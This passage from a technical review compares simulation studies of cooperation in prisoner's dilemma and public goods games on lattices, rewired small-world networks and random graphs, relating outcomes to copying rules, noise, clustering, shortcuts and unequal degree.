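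Comparing six neighbours with eight is a cleaner test of degree, because the clustering coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.43. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, did this on lattices of 200 × 200 players, using "honeycomb" to mean the six-neighbour hexagonal lattice. Their players met one random neighbour at a time and followed a version of the replicator rule, so the noise came mainly from chance encounters. Converted to the donation form, with b now the benefit, their thresholds for cooperators to survive were b/c of about 5.2 with six neighbours and 6.5 with eight. Cooperators took over completely above 9 and 31 respectively.

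Hauert and Szabó also ran a version in which a player and all its neighbours play a public goods game together. The payoffs are equivalent to those of a prisoner's dilemma between every pair in the group. In those terms, cooperators needed a b/c of about 3.7 in groups of five, 3.9 in groups of seven and 4.6 in groups of nine. Here too the required ratio rises with neighbourhood size, but only slowly. The thresholds differ from those for single encounters because players meet in groups and each score comes from many games at once.

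Extending the straight-front calculation beyond eight neighbours shows why large neighbourhoods approach the well-mixed outcome. Suppose that each player's neighbours are all the cells up to m rows and m columns away, so that m is 1 for eight neighbours and 2 for 24. A cooperator on the front has m(2m + 1) cooperating neighbours in the rows behind it and 2m more in its own row. The defector facing it has m(2m + 1). In the simplified game, the cooperator earns more only if

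b < 1 + 2/(2m + 1).

The limit falls from 5/3 with eight neighbours to 1.4 with 24 and 1.29 with 48, and it approaches 1 as the neighbourhood grows. In larger neighbourhoods, the two players on either side of the front share a larger fraction of their neighbours, so the cooperator gains less from being near other cooperators. Noise lowers the actual thresholds further, as the extinction of cooperators with 24 neighbours at b = 1.05 shows.

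In the well-mixed limit no noise level helps. With x as the share of cooperators, the Fermi rule then gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh[kx(b − 1)/(2K)],

which is negative for every finite K when b is above 1. More noise only slows the decline. The benefit of moderate noise on the square lattice thus depends on cooperators having neighbours who are more cooperative than the population as a whole.

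## Simulations that rewire a lattice into a small-world network

Most of the comparisons so far compare a lattice with a fully random network. Small-world networks lie between the two and are made by rewiring only some of the lattice's links. The exact theory for weak selection predicts that rewiring has no effect as long as every player keeps the same number of neighbours. Simulations with stronger selection do show effects, but their results conflict. Depending on the study, a small-world network has fewer cooperators than the original lattice, more, or fewer than both the lattice and the random network.

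Unless otherwise stated, b is the temptation in the simplified game.

### Players with memory

Duncan Watts, who devised the small-world model with Steven Strogatz, studied cooperation on these networks in his 1999 book *Small Worlds*. His players had memory, which most later models leave out. Some used a version of tit-for-tat for several neighbours, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Others used win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that paid well and changes one that did not. As Masuda and Aihara summarize his results, these strategies survived among defectors only below a critical rewiring probability p, where the network was still highly clustered. Watts also measured how long the shares of the strategies took to settle and related this time to the average path length.

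Some later studies found that cooperators without memory can survive on a rewired network. This may be surprising if even retaliators die out above a critical p, because a player who retaliates loses less to a defector than one who always cooperates.

### A ring with four neighbours

In *Social games in a social network*, Abramson and Kuperman (2000) placed 1,000 players without memory on a ring and rewired it by the Watts-Strogatz procedure, which gave players different numbers of neighbours. Half the players cooperated at the start. All players updated simultaneously by best-neighbour imitation, with ties between top earners broken at random. After each round, Abramson and Kuperman flipped the strategy of one random player, because the pattern froze without this noise.

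With four neighbours and b near 1.2, defectors made up nearly 40 per cent of the population at p = 0.1. On more regular and on more random networks they made up about 20 per cent. The small-world network was thus the worst of the three for cooperators. However, the pattern changed with the number of neighbours:

| Average degree | Share of defectors at b = 1.2 as p rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Clear peak near p = 0.1 |
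| 6 | Slight dip in the small-world range |
| 8 | Small peak in the small-world range |
| 10 and above | Changes in one direction only |

On the intact ring of degree 4, a player flipped to defection in a cooperating region has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.8. Those neighbours see no cooperator earning more than 4, so all four copy that player. The two outermost of the five defectors now earn 2.4 each and see a cooperator earning 3, so they turn back. The next two do the same one round later. The group therefore cycles through one, five and three defectors without end. The same cycle occurs at every b between 1 and 3/2.

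A defector introduced by a flip thus never disappears on its own, and flips add another in nearly every round. Since defectors settle at about 20 per cent instead of filling the ring, many of these groups must destroy or absorb one another when they meet. The cooperation level depends on this balance, and therefore on the rate of flips. One flip per round is an error rate of 0.1 per cent among 1,000 players but would be only 0.01 per cent among 10,000, so the figures of 20 and 40 per cent apply to this combination of size and noise.

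Shortcuts can upset the balance by letting a defector's strategy spread to a distant region and start another group there. Abramson and Kuperman's own conjecture is about how rewiring affects cooperators. With four neighbours, cooperators survive in small, compact groups. A little rewiring scatters the members of a group across the network, where each has more defectors to compete with. With more rewiring, they suggest, cooperators begin to reconnect over long distances. With more than four neighbours, defectors at the border of a group reach deeper into it, so only larger groups survive, and shortcuts may help by joining distant groups into large ones.

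This account does not explain the dip at degree 6, as they acknowledge. The dip may be due to the choice of b = 1.2, since at other values of b the networks of degree 6 behaved like those of degree 4. With six neighbours per player, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 5 × 1.2 = 6, the same as a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. Ties between the two strategies are therefore common and chance decides them, whereas a slightly higher or lower b would always favour one strategy. With four neighbours on the intact ring, b = 1.2 produces no such ties.

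Each point is an average of ten runs, each with a new network and starting pattern. The doubling of defectors at degree 4 is large enough to take seriously, but the slight dip and the small peak are less certain. The number of players who changed strategy each round followed a simpler pattern than the number of defectors. It was lowest on the ring, higher on small-world networks and highest on random ones, at every degree and every b that Abramson and Kuperman tried.

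### Eight neighbours: fewer cooperators, faster settling

Masuda and Aihara used degree-preserving rewiring, so each of their 3,600 players always had eight neighbours. They started once from a ring and once from an eight-neighbour square lattice of 60 × 60 cells, and used synchronous best-neighbour imitation without random flips. With 98 per cent of players cooperating at the start, the results fell into three ranges:

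| Temptation b | Cooperation level as p rises |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.3 | Close to 1 at every p |
| About 1.3 to 2.3 | Falls |
| Above about 2.3 | Zero at every p |

The limits differed slightly between the ring and the square lattice and moved to lower b as p rose. In the middle range, cooperators became fewer as clustering declined. There was no dip or peak in the small-world range.

These temptations look high compared with those reported earlier for eight neighbours, probably because each player also plays against itself. On the square lattice without self-play, clusters of cooperators stop growing at b = 5/3, and Segovia-Martin found almost no cooperators at b = 1.7. At the same b, Masuda and Aihara found that cooperators occupied a large part of the network when p was small. They also place the range in which the pattern never settles between 1.8 and 2.0, which is where it lies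 with self-play.

The ring supports the same conclusion. Suppose that cooperators fill one half of an intact ring with k = 8 and defectors fill the other. The defector nearest the boundary has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4b. The highest-earning cooperator among its neighbours has seven cooperating neighbours, and the highest-earning one among the neighbours of the cooperator nearest the boundary has eight.

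| | Cooperators advance if | Neither side moves if | Defectors advance if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-play | b < 7/4 | 7/4 < b < 2 | b > 2 |
| With self-play | b < 2 | 2 < b < 9/4 | b > 9/4 |

Masuda and Aihara's middle range extends up to about 2.3, which fits the limit of 9/4 with self-play but not the limit of 2 without it.

Masuda and Aihara also found that the population settled sooner as p rose, but with less cooperation. Their runs at b = 1.7 started from an equal mix of cooperators and defectors, with p set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.8. The network has 14,400 links, so the three smallest positive values rewire about 14, 144 and 1,440 of them. At small positive p, the population quickly reached a level of cooperation only slightly below that of the intact lattice.

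They attribute the level of cooperation to clustering and the speed to path length. The average path is about 225 links long on the intact ring and about four on a random network of the same size and degree. Rewiring increased the speed and reduced the number of cooperators more on the ring than on the square lattice.

Masuda and Aihara started one run with clusters of nine adjacent cooperators scattered among defectors, so that cooperators made up 1 per cent of the population. On a ring of 3,600 nodes, that is four clusters, separated by about 890 nodes on average. At b = 1.7 with self-play, the payoffs let each edge of a cluster advance two nodes per round, so an average gap takes more than 200 rounds to close. A shortcut from a cluster into the defectors' region starts a new colony of cooperators there long before the edge of a cluster arrives.

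This colony depends on self-play. The defector at the far end of the shortcut copies the high-scoring cooperator at the near end. Now a cooperator, it earns 1 from that cooperator and 1 from playing itself, for a total of 2, while its defecting neighbours earn 1.7 each by exploiting it. They copy it because it earns more, and the colony grows. Without self-play, the new cooperator would earn only 1, and its neighbours would go on defecting. Shortcuts would then speed up the spread of cooperation less than they did in these simulations.

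Masuda and Aihara also tried a noisy version of their copying rule, in which a smaller exponent m means more noise. With m = 20 at b = 1.6, and with m = 10 at b = 1.55, they saw the same trade-off, with fewer cooperators but faster settling. Noise lengthened the time to settle and lowered the temptation at which cooperators could keep a given share. With still more noise, the runs no longer approached a steady level. Their result therefore holds under moderate noise around best-neighbour imitation, but this does not show that it holds for the Fermi rule.

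Segovia-Martin's random regular graph corresponds to the fully rewired end of the same process, with the same degree but no self-play. He also found less cooperation on the random graph than on the lattice. At b = 1.45, cooperation on the random graph had fallen to 0.19, with cooperators scattered over an average of about 180 unstable clusters per run, while most players on the lattice still cooperated. He studied no partly rewired networks, so his results do not show how much rewiring it takes to lose the cooperators.

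### Are small worlds the best compromise?

From this exchange of cooperators for speed, Masuda and Aihara conclude that small-world networks are the optimal structure once one takes the speed of cooperation's spread into account. The conclusion rests on a ranking of outcomes, which they state openly:

1. The population settles quickly with many cooperators.
2. It settles slowly with many cooperators.
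3. It settles slowly with many defectors.
4. It settles quickly with many defectors.

Under this ranking, a different network is best in each of the three ranges of b. At b = 1.1, nearly everyone ends up cooperating on every network, so the most random network is best because it settles fastest. At b = 3.0, everyone ends up defecting, so the intact lattice is best because it settles most slowly. The small world can be best only in the middle range. Masuda and Aihara partly recognize this, since they write that short paths merely speed up the approach to the final state, whatever it is.

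Even in the middle range, the small world comes first only if its level of cooperation, slightly lower than the lattice's, still counts as "many". The ranking puts the number of cooperators before speed and sets no limit on how much cooperation can be given up for speed. Masuda and Aihara found no value of p that combined the lattice's level of cooperation with rapid settling, and in their conclusions they call the small world "quasi-optimal".

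Another measure is total cooperation over a period, which makes the answer depend on the length of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lattice takes 200 rounds to reach 95 per cent cooperation and a small world takes 50 rounds to reach 90 per cent, and ignore any cooperation before then. After T rounds the totals are 0.95(T − 200) for the lattice and 0.90(T − 50) for the small world. The small world has the higher total until T = 2,900, when the lattice overtakes it. A population whose conditions often change might therefore do better on a small-world network, and one that stays undisturbed for long might do better on a lattice.

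Masuda and Aihara also suggest that their result may explain why real networks self-organize into small worlds. Their simulations cannot test this, because the players never choose or change their links. An individual player gains nothing from belonging to a population that settles quickly, so some further process would have to favour such networks.

### Noisy copying on a square lattice

Under the Fermi rule, rewiring can have the opposite effect. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, started from the four-neighbour square lattice and swapped links without changing anyone's degree. They used noise level K = 0.1, one-at-a-time updating and between 160,000 and a million players. Their game was the donation form, rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1. The single parameter is the ratio of the cost to the net benefit,

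r = c/(b − c),

where b is the benefit, and the payoffs are T = 1 + r, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −r.

On the lattice, cooperators died out at r = 0.02112. The ratio of benefit to cost is 1 + 1/r, so a cooperator had to give each neighbour a benefit more than 48 times its cost. Pair approximation puts the threshold at r = 0.290:

| Four neighbours, K = 0.1 | Extinction threshold r | Equivalent b/c |
|---|---|---|
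| Simulation on the square lattice | 0.02112 | 48.3 |
| Pair approximation | 0.290 | 4.4 |

The approximation correctly predicts that cooperators survive at low r, but it overestimates the threshold almost fourteenfold. Hauert and Szabó explain that it cannot describe the small clusters in which cooperators survive when they are close to extinction. It also gives the same answer for the lattice, the small world and the random graph, because it uses only the number of neighbours, which is four in all three. This kind of calculation therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of rewiring at this noise level.

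In the simulations, cooperators performed best on the random regular graph, worst on the square lattice, and in between on a small-world network with 3 per cent of the links rewired. On a lattice of 400 × 400 cells, 3 per cent is about 9,600 of 320,000 links, so most of the lattice's loops of four remain intact. Hauert and Szabó call the result surprising, since one would expect rewiring to harm cooperators by breaking up their neighbourhoods.

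Rewiring also changed how cooperators disappeared. On the square lattice, the cooperation level near the threshold fell as (0.02112 − r) to the power 0.57, a steep decline typical of directed percolation in two dimensions. On the random graph and the small-world network, it fell in proportion to the distance from the threshold. A few long-range links were enough to give the small-world network the same kind of transition as the random graph, although its cooperation level stayed between those of the lattice and the random graph.

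This finding does not refute Masuda and Aihara's, because the four-neighbour lattice has no triangles for rewiring to destroy, and players copied a random neighbour, with some error, instead of the best-paid one. All the gains also occurred in a mild form of the dilemma. At the lattice's threshold, a defector earns only about 2 per cent more from a cooperator than another cooperator would, and a cooperator loses a similarly small amount to a defector.

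### More noise and more neighbours

Pereira and colleagues combined the Watts-Strogatz procedure with the Fermi rule. They used rings of degree 4 and 16, with up to a million players, and rewired the links with probability p = 0, 0.1 or 1. Their noise level was K = 1, ten times that of Hauert and Szabó. Players updated their strategies one at a time and did not play against themselves.

In the simplified game, the range of temptations over which cooperators and defectors coexisted widened as p rose, at both degrees. This range hardly exists on the intact ring of degree 4, where the outcome jumps from full cooperation to full defection. A wider range does not necessarily help cooperators, because it can begin at temptations where they would otherwise have taken over. Pereira and colleagues therefore mapped the game over T from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0, on networks of 10,000 players. The region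 of full cooperation grew with randomness, and they conclude that rewiring at p = 0.1 promotes cooperation when T is close to 1.

The gain occurred only in a small region of the map near T = 1 and S = 0. Over most of the prisoner's dilemma region, defectors took over at every value of p. The results resemble those of Hauert and Szabó in this respect, although the ring of degree 4 has a clustering coefficient of 1/2 and the four-neighbour square lattice has a coefficient of 0. Noise may explain the agreement, since triangles helped cooperators only at low noise in Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki's comparisons of four-neighbour networks.

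More neighbours made the game harder for cooperators. On rewired networks, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wider range of temptations at degree 16 than at degree 4, but this was because full cooperation ended at a lower temptation. At p = 1, the outcome resembled that on a random regular graph for degree 4 and that on an annealed network for degree 16. In an annealed network, links change faster than players change strategies, so players have no lasting neighbours and the population is close to well-mixed.

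The intact ring has a clustering coefficient of 0.70 at degree 16 and 0.50 at degree 4, so higher clustering did not offset the effect of larger neighbourhoods. The comparison is imperfect because the same K means less noise at degree 16 and rewiring also made degrees unequal.

### Death-birth updating away from weak selection

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, simulated death-birth updating with medium-strength selection (w = 0.5) on Watts-Strogatz rings of 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours. They used the donation form of the game with a benefit of 1.8 and a cost of 0.3, so b/c was 6, above the average degree of four. For each rewiring probability p, they ran 100 simulations of a million updates each, or a thousand per player, and drew the initial number of cooperators at random.

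| Rewiring probability p | Mean cooperation level | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias set out to confirm that cooperators persist when b/c exceeds the average degree, and cooperators did persist in every run. But rewiring lowered the share of cooperators by 14 percentage points, about 12 of them by p = 0.1. At that point the clustering coefficient had fallen only from 0.50 to 0.36, but paths were already far shorter than on the ring.

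The weak-selection theory does not predict a loss of this kind. Estimated from the average degree of a neighbour, the critical b/c would rise only from 4.0 to about 4.1 at p = 0.1 because of unequal degrees. But that estimate assumes averaged payoffs, whereas Cameron and Cintrón-Arias summed them. At w = 0.5, payoffs also influence how cooperators and defectors arrange themselves.

Their formula sets a player's fitness at 0.5 plus half its payoff, not counting the site being filled. On the intact ring, a cooperator whose three other neighbours all defect has a fitness of 0.05. A cooperator with five neighbours, four of whom defect, can have a fitness of −0.1, but a share of a probability cannot be negative. Players with negative fitness exist only on the rewired networks, where they could exaggerate the decline. They should be rare when two thirds of the population cooperates, so they are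 unlikely to account for all of it.

### Recent results for public goods games

Two studies from 2026 compare lattices with small-world networks in the public goods game, in which the common pot grows by a factor r (unrelated to the cost ratio above) before the whole group shares it. Each player plays in the game centred on itself and in those centred on its neighbours. Payoffs therefore also depend on neighbours of neighbours, and the results do not translate directly into thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma.

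In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues simulated 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours, on a ring and on Watts-Strogatz networks with p = 0.05. All players updated at the same time. Each picked a neighbour at random and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability that rose with the difference in earnings. The researchers averaged 300 runs for each whole-number value of r from 1 to 5.

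| Factor r | Ring | Small world, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Cooperators die out | Cooperators die out |
| 3 | Either full defection or high cooperation, depending on the run | Defection, with a few cooperators surviving in rare runs |
| 4 | Large majority of cooperators | Similar to the ring |

In a single group of five at r = 3, a contribution of 1 gives each of the other four members 0.6. The contributor's net cost is 0.4, or 0.1 per partner, which is equivalent to a b/c of 6 between every pair. At r = 4 the equivalent ratio is 16. The small world thus needed a more favourable game than the ring, but the tested values are too far apart to show how much more favourable.

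Manfredi and colleagues also let players give some weight to conformity, meaning how common a strategy was in their neighbourhood. On the ring, even slight conformity removed the last isolated defectors at r = 4 and above, because defection was rare among their neighbours despite its high payoff. With strong conformity, cooperators always took over at r = 3 and above. On the small world, average cooperation levels hardly changed, and strong conformity only occasionally reversed the outcome at r = 3 or 4. Rewiring 5 per cent of the links evidently weakened whatever protected clusters of cooperators on the ring.

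The second study ties part of the reward to conduct. In the model of Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, a fraction α of the pot goes to all members equally. The rest goes to members according to scores from their neighbours, which are positive for cooperators and negative for defectors. Scores also build up a reputation, and a good reputation makes a player more likely to be copied. Players used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. With r = 3, a square lattice and a small-world network with p = 0.1 gave these outcomes:

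| Equal share α | Square lattice | Small world |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Defection | Defection |
| 0.9 | Cooperation falls at first, then recovers to a steady level | Cooperation fails |
| 0.8 | Coexistence | Coexistence |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that performance pay works on different networks. That is fair for α of 0.8 or less, but at α = 0.9 rewiring alone decided whether cooperation survived. The initial fall in cooperation on the lattice suggests that cooperators there survived a phase in which only their clusters remained, and that cooperators on the small-world network did not survive it.

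In both studies, then, rewiring hurt cooperators only in a narrow range of payoffs. Outside that range, the game was either too harsh for them on both networks or mild enough for them on both. Researchers who compare the networks at a single payoff value can easily miss the range and report no effect.

### Where the results conflict

The results disagree most when players have an average of four neighbours. At a rewiring probability of p = 0.1, Abramson and Kuperman found about twice as many defectors as on the intact ring, and Cameron and Cintrón-Arias also found fewer cooperators. Pereira and colleagues found that the same amount of rewiring, on the same kind of ring, helped cooperators when the temptation to defect was close to 1. Full rewiring returned cooperation to about its original level in Abramson and Kuperman's simulations, but not in Cameron and Cintrón-Arias's. Hauert and Szabó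 found that rewiring increased cooperation, but they started from a different lattice.

The copying rule is the most obvious possible explanation for why some studies found gains and others losses. Both gains occurred under the Fermi rule in a pairwise game, while all the losses in pairwise games occurred under best-neighbour imitation or death-birth updating. But the studies also differ in noise, payoffs, starting lattice and whether rewiring made degrees unequal, and Li and colleagues found a loss under the Fermi rule in a different game. Among the studies of pairwise games, only Masuda and Aihara's varied the copying rule on the same rewired networks, and the rules it tested were all close to best-neighbour imitation.

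| Study | Starting network and degree | Copying rule | Payoffs | Effect of rewiring on cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | Ring | Strategies with memory | Repeated game | Die out above a critical p |
| Abramson and Kuperman | Ring, k = 4 to 10 and above, 1,000 players | Best neighbour, one flip per round | b = 1.2 | k = 4: fewest near p = 0.1; varies with k |
| Masuda and Aihara | Ring and square, k = 8, 3,600 players | Best neighbour | b from 1.3 to 2.3 | Fewer, but faster settling |
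| Segovia-Martin | Square, k = 8, 10,000 players | Best neighbour | b from 1.2 to 1.65 | Fewer on the random graph |
| Hauert and Szabó | Square, k = 4, up to 1,000,000 players | Fermi, K = 0.1 | Donation form, c/(b − c) near 0.02 | More; most on the random graph |
| Pereira and colleagues | Ring, k = 4 and 16, up to 1,000,000 players | Fermi, K = 1 | T close to 1, S close to 0 | More |
| Cameron and Cintrón-Arias | Ring, k = 4, 1,000 players | Death-birth, w = 0.5 | Donation form, b/c = 6 | Fewer |
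| Manfredi and colleagues | Ring, k = 4, 1,000 players | Random neighbour, only if better paid | Public goods, r = 3 | Fewer |
| Li and colleagues | Square, 2,500 players | Fermi, K = 0.1, with reputation | Public goods, r = 3, α = 0.9 | Die out |

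## Simulations that separate clustering, shortcuts and unequal degree

Ordinary Watts-Strogatz rewiring changes clustering, path length and node degrees together, so studies that use it can't identify which change made cooperation rise or fall. Other researchers have compared networks that differ in one of these features and match, or nearly match, in the others. Their results explain much of the disagreement about cooperation in small-world networks.

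Unless otherwise stated, b is the temptation in the simplified game, and players add up their payoffs over all neighbours.

### Triangles or lasting partners

Players on a lattice keep the same partners from round to round, and on many lattices those partners also play each other. In *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001) tested which of these two properties sustains cooperation.

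The 256 players occupied a 16 × 16 grid, each with four neighbours. Unlike most players in this literature, they had memory. Each pair played the prisoner's dilemma four times in a row, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A strategy consisted of the probabilities of cooperating on the first move, after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection. At the end of each period, a player copied the best scorer it had met if that player had done better. Copying was error-prone, and one comparison in ten came out wrong.

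Cohen and colleagues then kept everything the same except who met whom. They ran 30 populations for 2,500 periods under each arrangement:

| Partners | Runs that ever reached high cooperation | Mean payoff per move | Share of later time at high cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 30% | 1.09 | 1.5% |
| Four-neighbour lattice | 100% | 2.56 | 99.7% |
| Fixed random partners, four each | 100% | 2.58 | 99.5% |
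| Fixed random partners, 30% replaced by strangers each period | 100% | 2.10 | 40% |
| Fixed random partners, 50% replaced by strangers each period | 93% | 1.26 | 6% |

The fixed random network sustained cooperation as well as the lattice did, so Cohen and colleagues concluded that keeping the same partners is enough. If neighbours copy a player's strategy, the player faces that strategy in the next period. Cooperators and their neighbours therefore gain from the copying, while exploiters lose.

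We can learn little about triangles from this comparison, however, because the four-neighbour lattice has none. Cohen and colleagues call it clustered because the neighbours of two paired players are often paired themselves, which describes the lattice's loops of four links. Its clustering coefficient is zero, compared with about 0.01 for a random network of the same size and degree. Cohen and colleagues do not rule out an effect of clustering, and mention small positive effects in other runs.

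Three years later, Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli reached the opposite conclusion in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their game, a player chooses how much to invest in its partners. An investment I lowers the player's payoff by 0.7I and raises the partner's by 8(1 − e^(−I)), so the benefit grows more slowly as the investment rises. Players copy the investment of their neighbour with the highest payoff, with occasional small mutations.

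On a lattice of 70 × 70 cells with eight neighbours each, the average investment rose from almost zero to about 1.05. The straight-front calculation gives the same figure. With eight neighbours, a front of more generous players advances if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 4. For a small increase in investment, that ratio is 8e^(−I)/0.7, which falls to 4 at I = 1.05. Cooperation also survived in much larger neighbourhoods. The average investment was still about 1.05 with 24 neighbours, 0.85 with 48 and 0.6 with 80, but only 0.04 with 120.

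Ifti and colleagues then compared two kinds of irregular network with 6,000 players. The first was a model of acquaintance, in which people meet through someone they both know, so triangles are common. The second was a random network with hardly any triangles. Cooperation disappeared at an average of about 150 neighbours per player in the first and about 20 in the second. They regard this as a very strong argument that clustering sustains cooperation.

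The two networks also differ in how unequal their degrees are, because introductions through friends give some people far more acquaintances than others. Unequal degree can help cooperators by itself, so the lattice results, where every player has the same number of neighbours, are better evidence. Cooperation still survived on the lattice when each player had 80 neighbours, four times the limit for the random network.

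### The same test for 1,681 games

Roca and colleagues resolved the contradiction with a much larger set of simulations. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which produced 1,681 games, about a quarter of them prisoner's dilemmas. For each game they ran 100 simulations with 10,000 players, usually for 10,000 rounds, and measured cooperation over the last tenth of the rounds. They repeated this for lattices and random regular graphs of degree 4, 6 and 8, and for several copying rules.

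Under best-neighbour imitation, the four-neighbour lattice and the random graph of degree 4 gave nearly the same results, with the boundaries between cooperation and defection in the same places. At degrees 6 and 8, where the lattices contain triangles, they had many more cooperators than the random graphs. Cohen and colleagues had looked for an effect of clustering using a lattice without any, whereas Ifti and colleagues had used highly clustered networks.

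As on the kagome lattice, triangles help by supporting new cooperators. A player that copies a cooperator is probably also linked to some of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours. Pereira and colleagues likewise describe three mutually linked players as the smallest cluster that can shelter cooperators.

Under the replicator rule and the other chance-based rules, lattices made practically no difference to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at any degree. Triangles had clear effects under those rules only in other games, especially the stag hunt, in which T is below 1 and S below 0, so the best reply is to do whatever the partner does. The evidence in this sweep that triangles help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore comes from best-neighbour imitation. Roca and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and reject the common view that spatial structure helps cooperators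 under almost any rule.

Roca and colleagues' finding of "practically no difference" is right for the prisoner's dilemma as a whole, but it does not rule out real effects in the mildest games, where most studies with noisy copying have worked. The mildest donation game in their sweep has T = 1.05 and S = −0.05. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó's cooperators had already died out on the four-neighbour lattice at T = 1.021 and S = −0.021. Roca and colleagues also judged the effect by its average over the whole prisoner's dilemma region, a square with sides of length 1. A corner of that square 0.05 wide and 0.05 high makes up 0.25 per cent of its area, so even a change from no cooperation to full cooperation there would move the average by only 0.0025.

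Roca and colleagues also tested small-world networks, which they made by reshuffling links in the eight-neighbour lattice with probability 0.01 without changing any node's degree. This moves about 400 of 40,000 links and lowers the clustering coefficient only from 0.43 to about 0.42, but it shortens paths drastically. Under all four rules in this comparison, the maps of cooperation for the lattice and the small world were almost identical. Other rewiring probabilities gave very similar results as long as the triangles remained. The population settled faster on the small world, which agrees with Masuda and Aihara's view that clustering determines the share of cooperators and path length determines how fast the population settles.

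This test isolates the effect of shortcuts about as well as possible, because degree and clustering hardly change. Shortcuts alone do not change the cooperation level much on a two-dimensional lattice with eight neighbours. The test does not cover rewiring probabilities of 0.1 or 0.2, which destroy a quarter to a half of the triangles, and rings behave differently.

### Equal and unequal numbers of neighbours

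One can see the effect of unequal degree by rewiring the same lattice in two ways, once by swapping the ends of links and once by the ordinary Watts-Strogatz procedure. Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco (2005), in *Epidemic spreading and cooperation dynamics on homogeneous small-world networks*, studied cooperation on small worlds in which every player has the same degree. According to Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010), in *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, Santos and colleagues found that cooperation increased on these networks, but less than on networks with unequal degrees.

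In *Randomness enhances cooperation* (2018, first published in 2007), Ren, Wang and Qi made the comparison over the whole range of p. They started from a ring of 1,000 players with six neighbours each and used the Fermi rule with K = 0.08 and synchronous updating. Each point is an average over ten networks with ten runs each.

| Temptation b | Links swapped, all degrees equal |
|---|---|
| Below 1.04 | Most cooperators on the intact ring; fewer as p rises |
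| Above 1.04 | Cooperators nearly extinct at p = 0 and at p = 1, most numerous near p = 0.2 |
| Higher still | No cooperators at any p |

Small-world networks supported more cooperation than either the ring or the random network, but only within a limited range of the temptation b. Peak cooperation fell as b rose, and the range shrank as noise increased.

With ordinary Watts-Strogatz rewiring, the peak disappeared. At b = 1.08 and b = 1.16, cooperation rose quickly until p = 0.2 and then stayed on a plateau up to the random network. The plateau was clearly higher than the peak with equal degrees. At p = 0.2 the two procedures leave about the same share of triangles, roughly half, but the standard deviation of degree is zero under swapping and about 1.0 under Watts-Strogatz rewiring, rising to 1.7 at p = 1. Ren and colleagues conclude that unequal degree keeps cooperation high where a network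 with equal degrees would lose it.

A player with many neighbours has more influence because others compare total payoffs. Suppose that a player has ten neighbours, five of them cooperators, and that b = 1.1. It earns 5 if it cooperates and 5.5 if it defects. Its neighbours have about six links each and earn around 3, so they tend to copy it in either case. Once all ten have done so, it earns 10 if it cooperates and nothing if it defects. Being copied therefore makes a well-connected cooperator harder to displace, but it leaves a well-connected defector with no payoff, so a cooperating neighbour can then convert it.

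Fu, Liu and Wang, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*, tested this account by changing how players count their payoffs. They added 1,000 shortcuts to a ring of 2,001 players with four neighbours each, following Mark Newman and Duncan Watts's variant of the small-world model, which adds links without removing any. One end of each shortcut went to a player drawn from a chosen group of hubs. With 41 hubs, each hub had about 29 neighbours on average. When the group included every player, the shortcuts were spread evenly across the ring. Only the distribution of links differed between the two cases, not the number. Players used the replicator rule.

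Cooperation was highest when the shortcuts led to a small group of hubs. It was lower when they were spread evenly or all led to a single hub. A defector at a single hub could spread its strategy to the whole ring, and there was no other hub to reverse this. When Fu and colleagues let players compare average payoffs per neighbour instead of totals, the number of hubs made almost no difference, at b = 1.1 or at b = 1.3. Unequal degree therefore helped cooperation because players compared total payoffs. This fits the theory for weak selection, in which players average their payoffs and unequal degree slightly raises the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires.

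*Intermediate levels of network heterogeneity provide the best evolutionary outcomes* also reports that an intermediate range of degree inequality is best in the prisoner's dilemma. It adds that, as inequality grows, the outcome depends increasingly on how a few influential players start. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos find that, at the level of the population, cooperators and defectors coexist on networks with equal degrees, whereas unequal degrees lead to coordination, in which a strategy that is common enough takes over.

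The evidence from Watts-Strogatz networks is harder to interpret for the public goods game. *Public goods games on any population structure* calculates how much the common pot must grow for selection to favour cooperation, averaging over 1,000 random networks of 100 players at each setting. The pot needs to grow less on Watts-Strogatz networks with higher clustering. But these networks have unequal degrees as soon as p is above zero, so comparing results across p mixes the effects of clustering and unequal degree. In the same calculation for networks with a few very large hubs, more unequal degrees again first help cooperation and then hinder it.

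### Shortcuts added to an intact ring

Adding links leaves every triangle in place, so it comes closer than rewiring to isolating the effect of shortcuts. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007) added links to a ring of degree 4 with between 100,000 and a million players. They prevented hubs by limiting each player to five neighbours. They also averaged payoffs per neighbour and multiplied by four, so having more neighbours did not in itself raise a player's payoff. Players updated their strategies one at a time using the Fermi rule.

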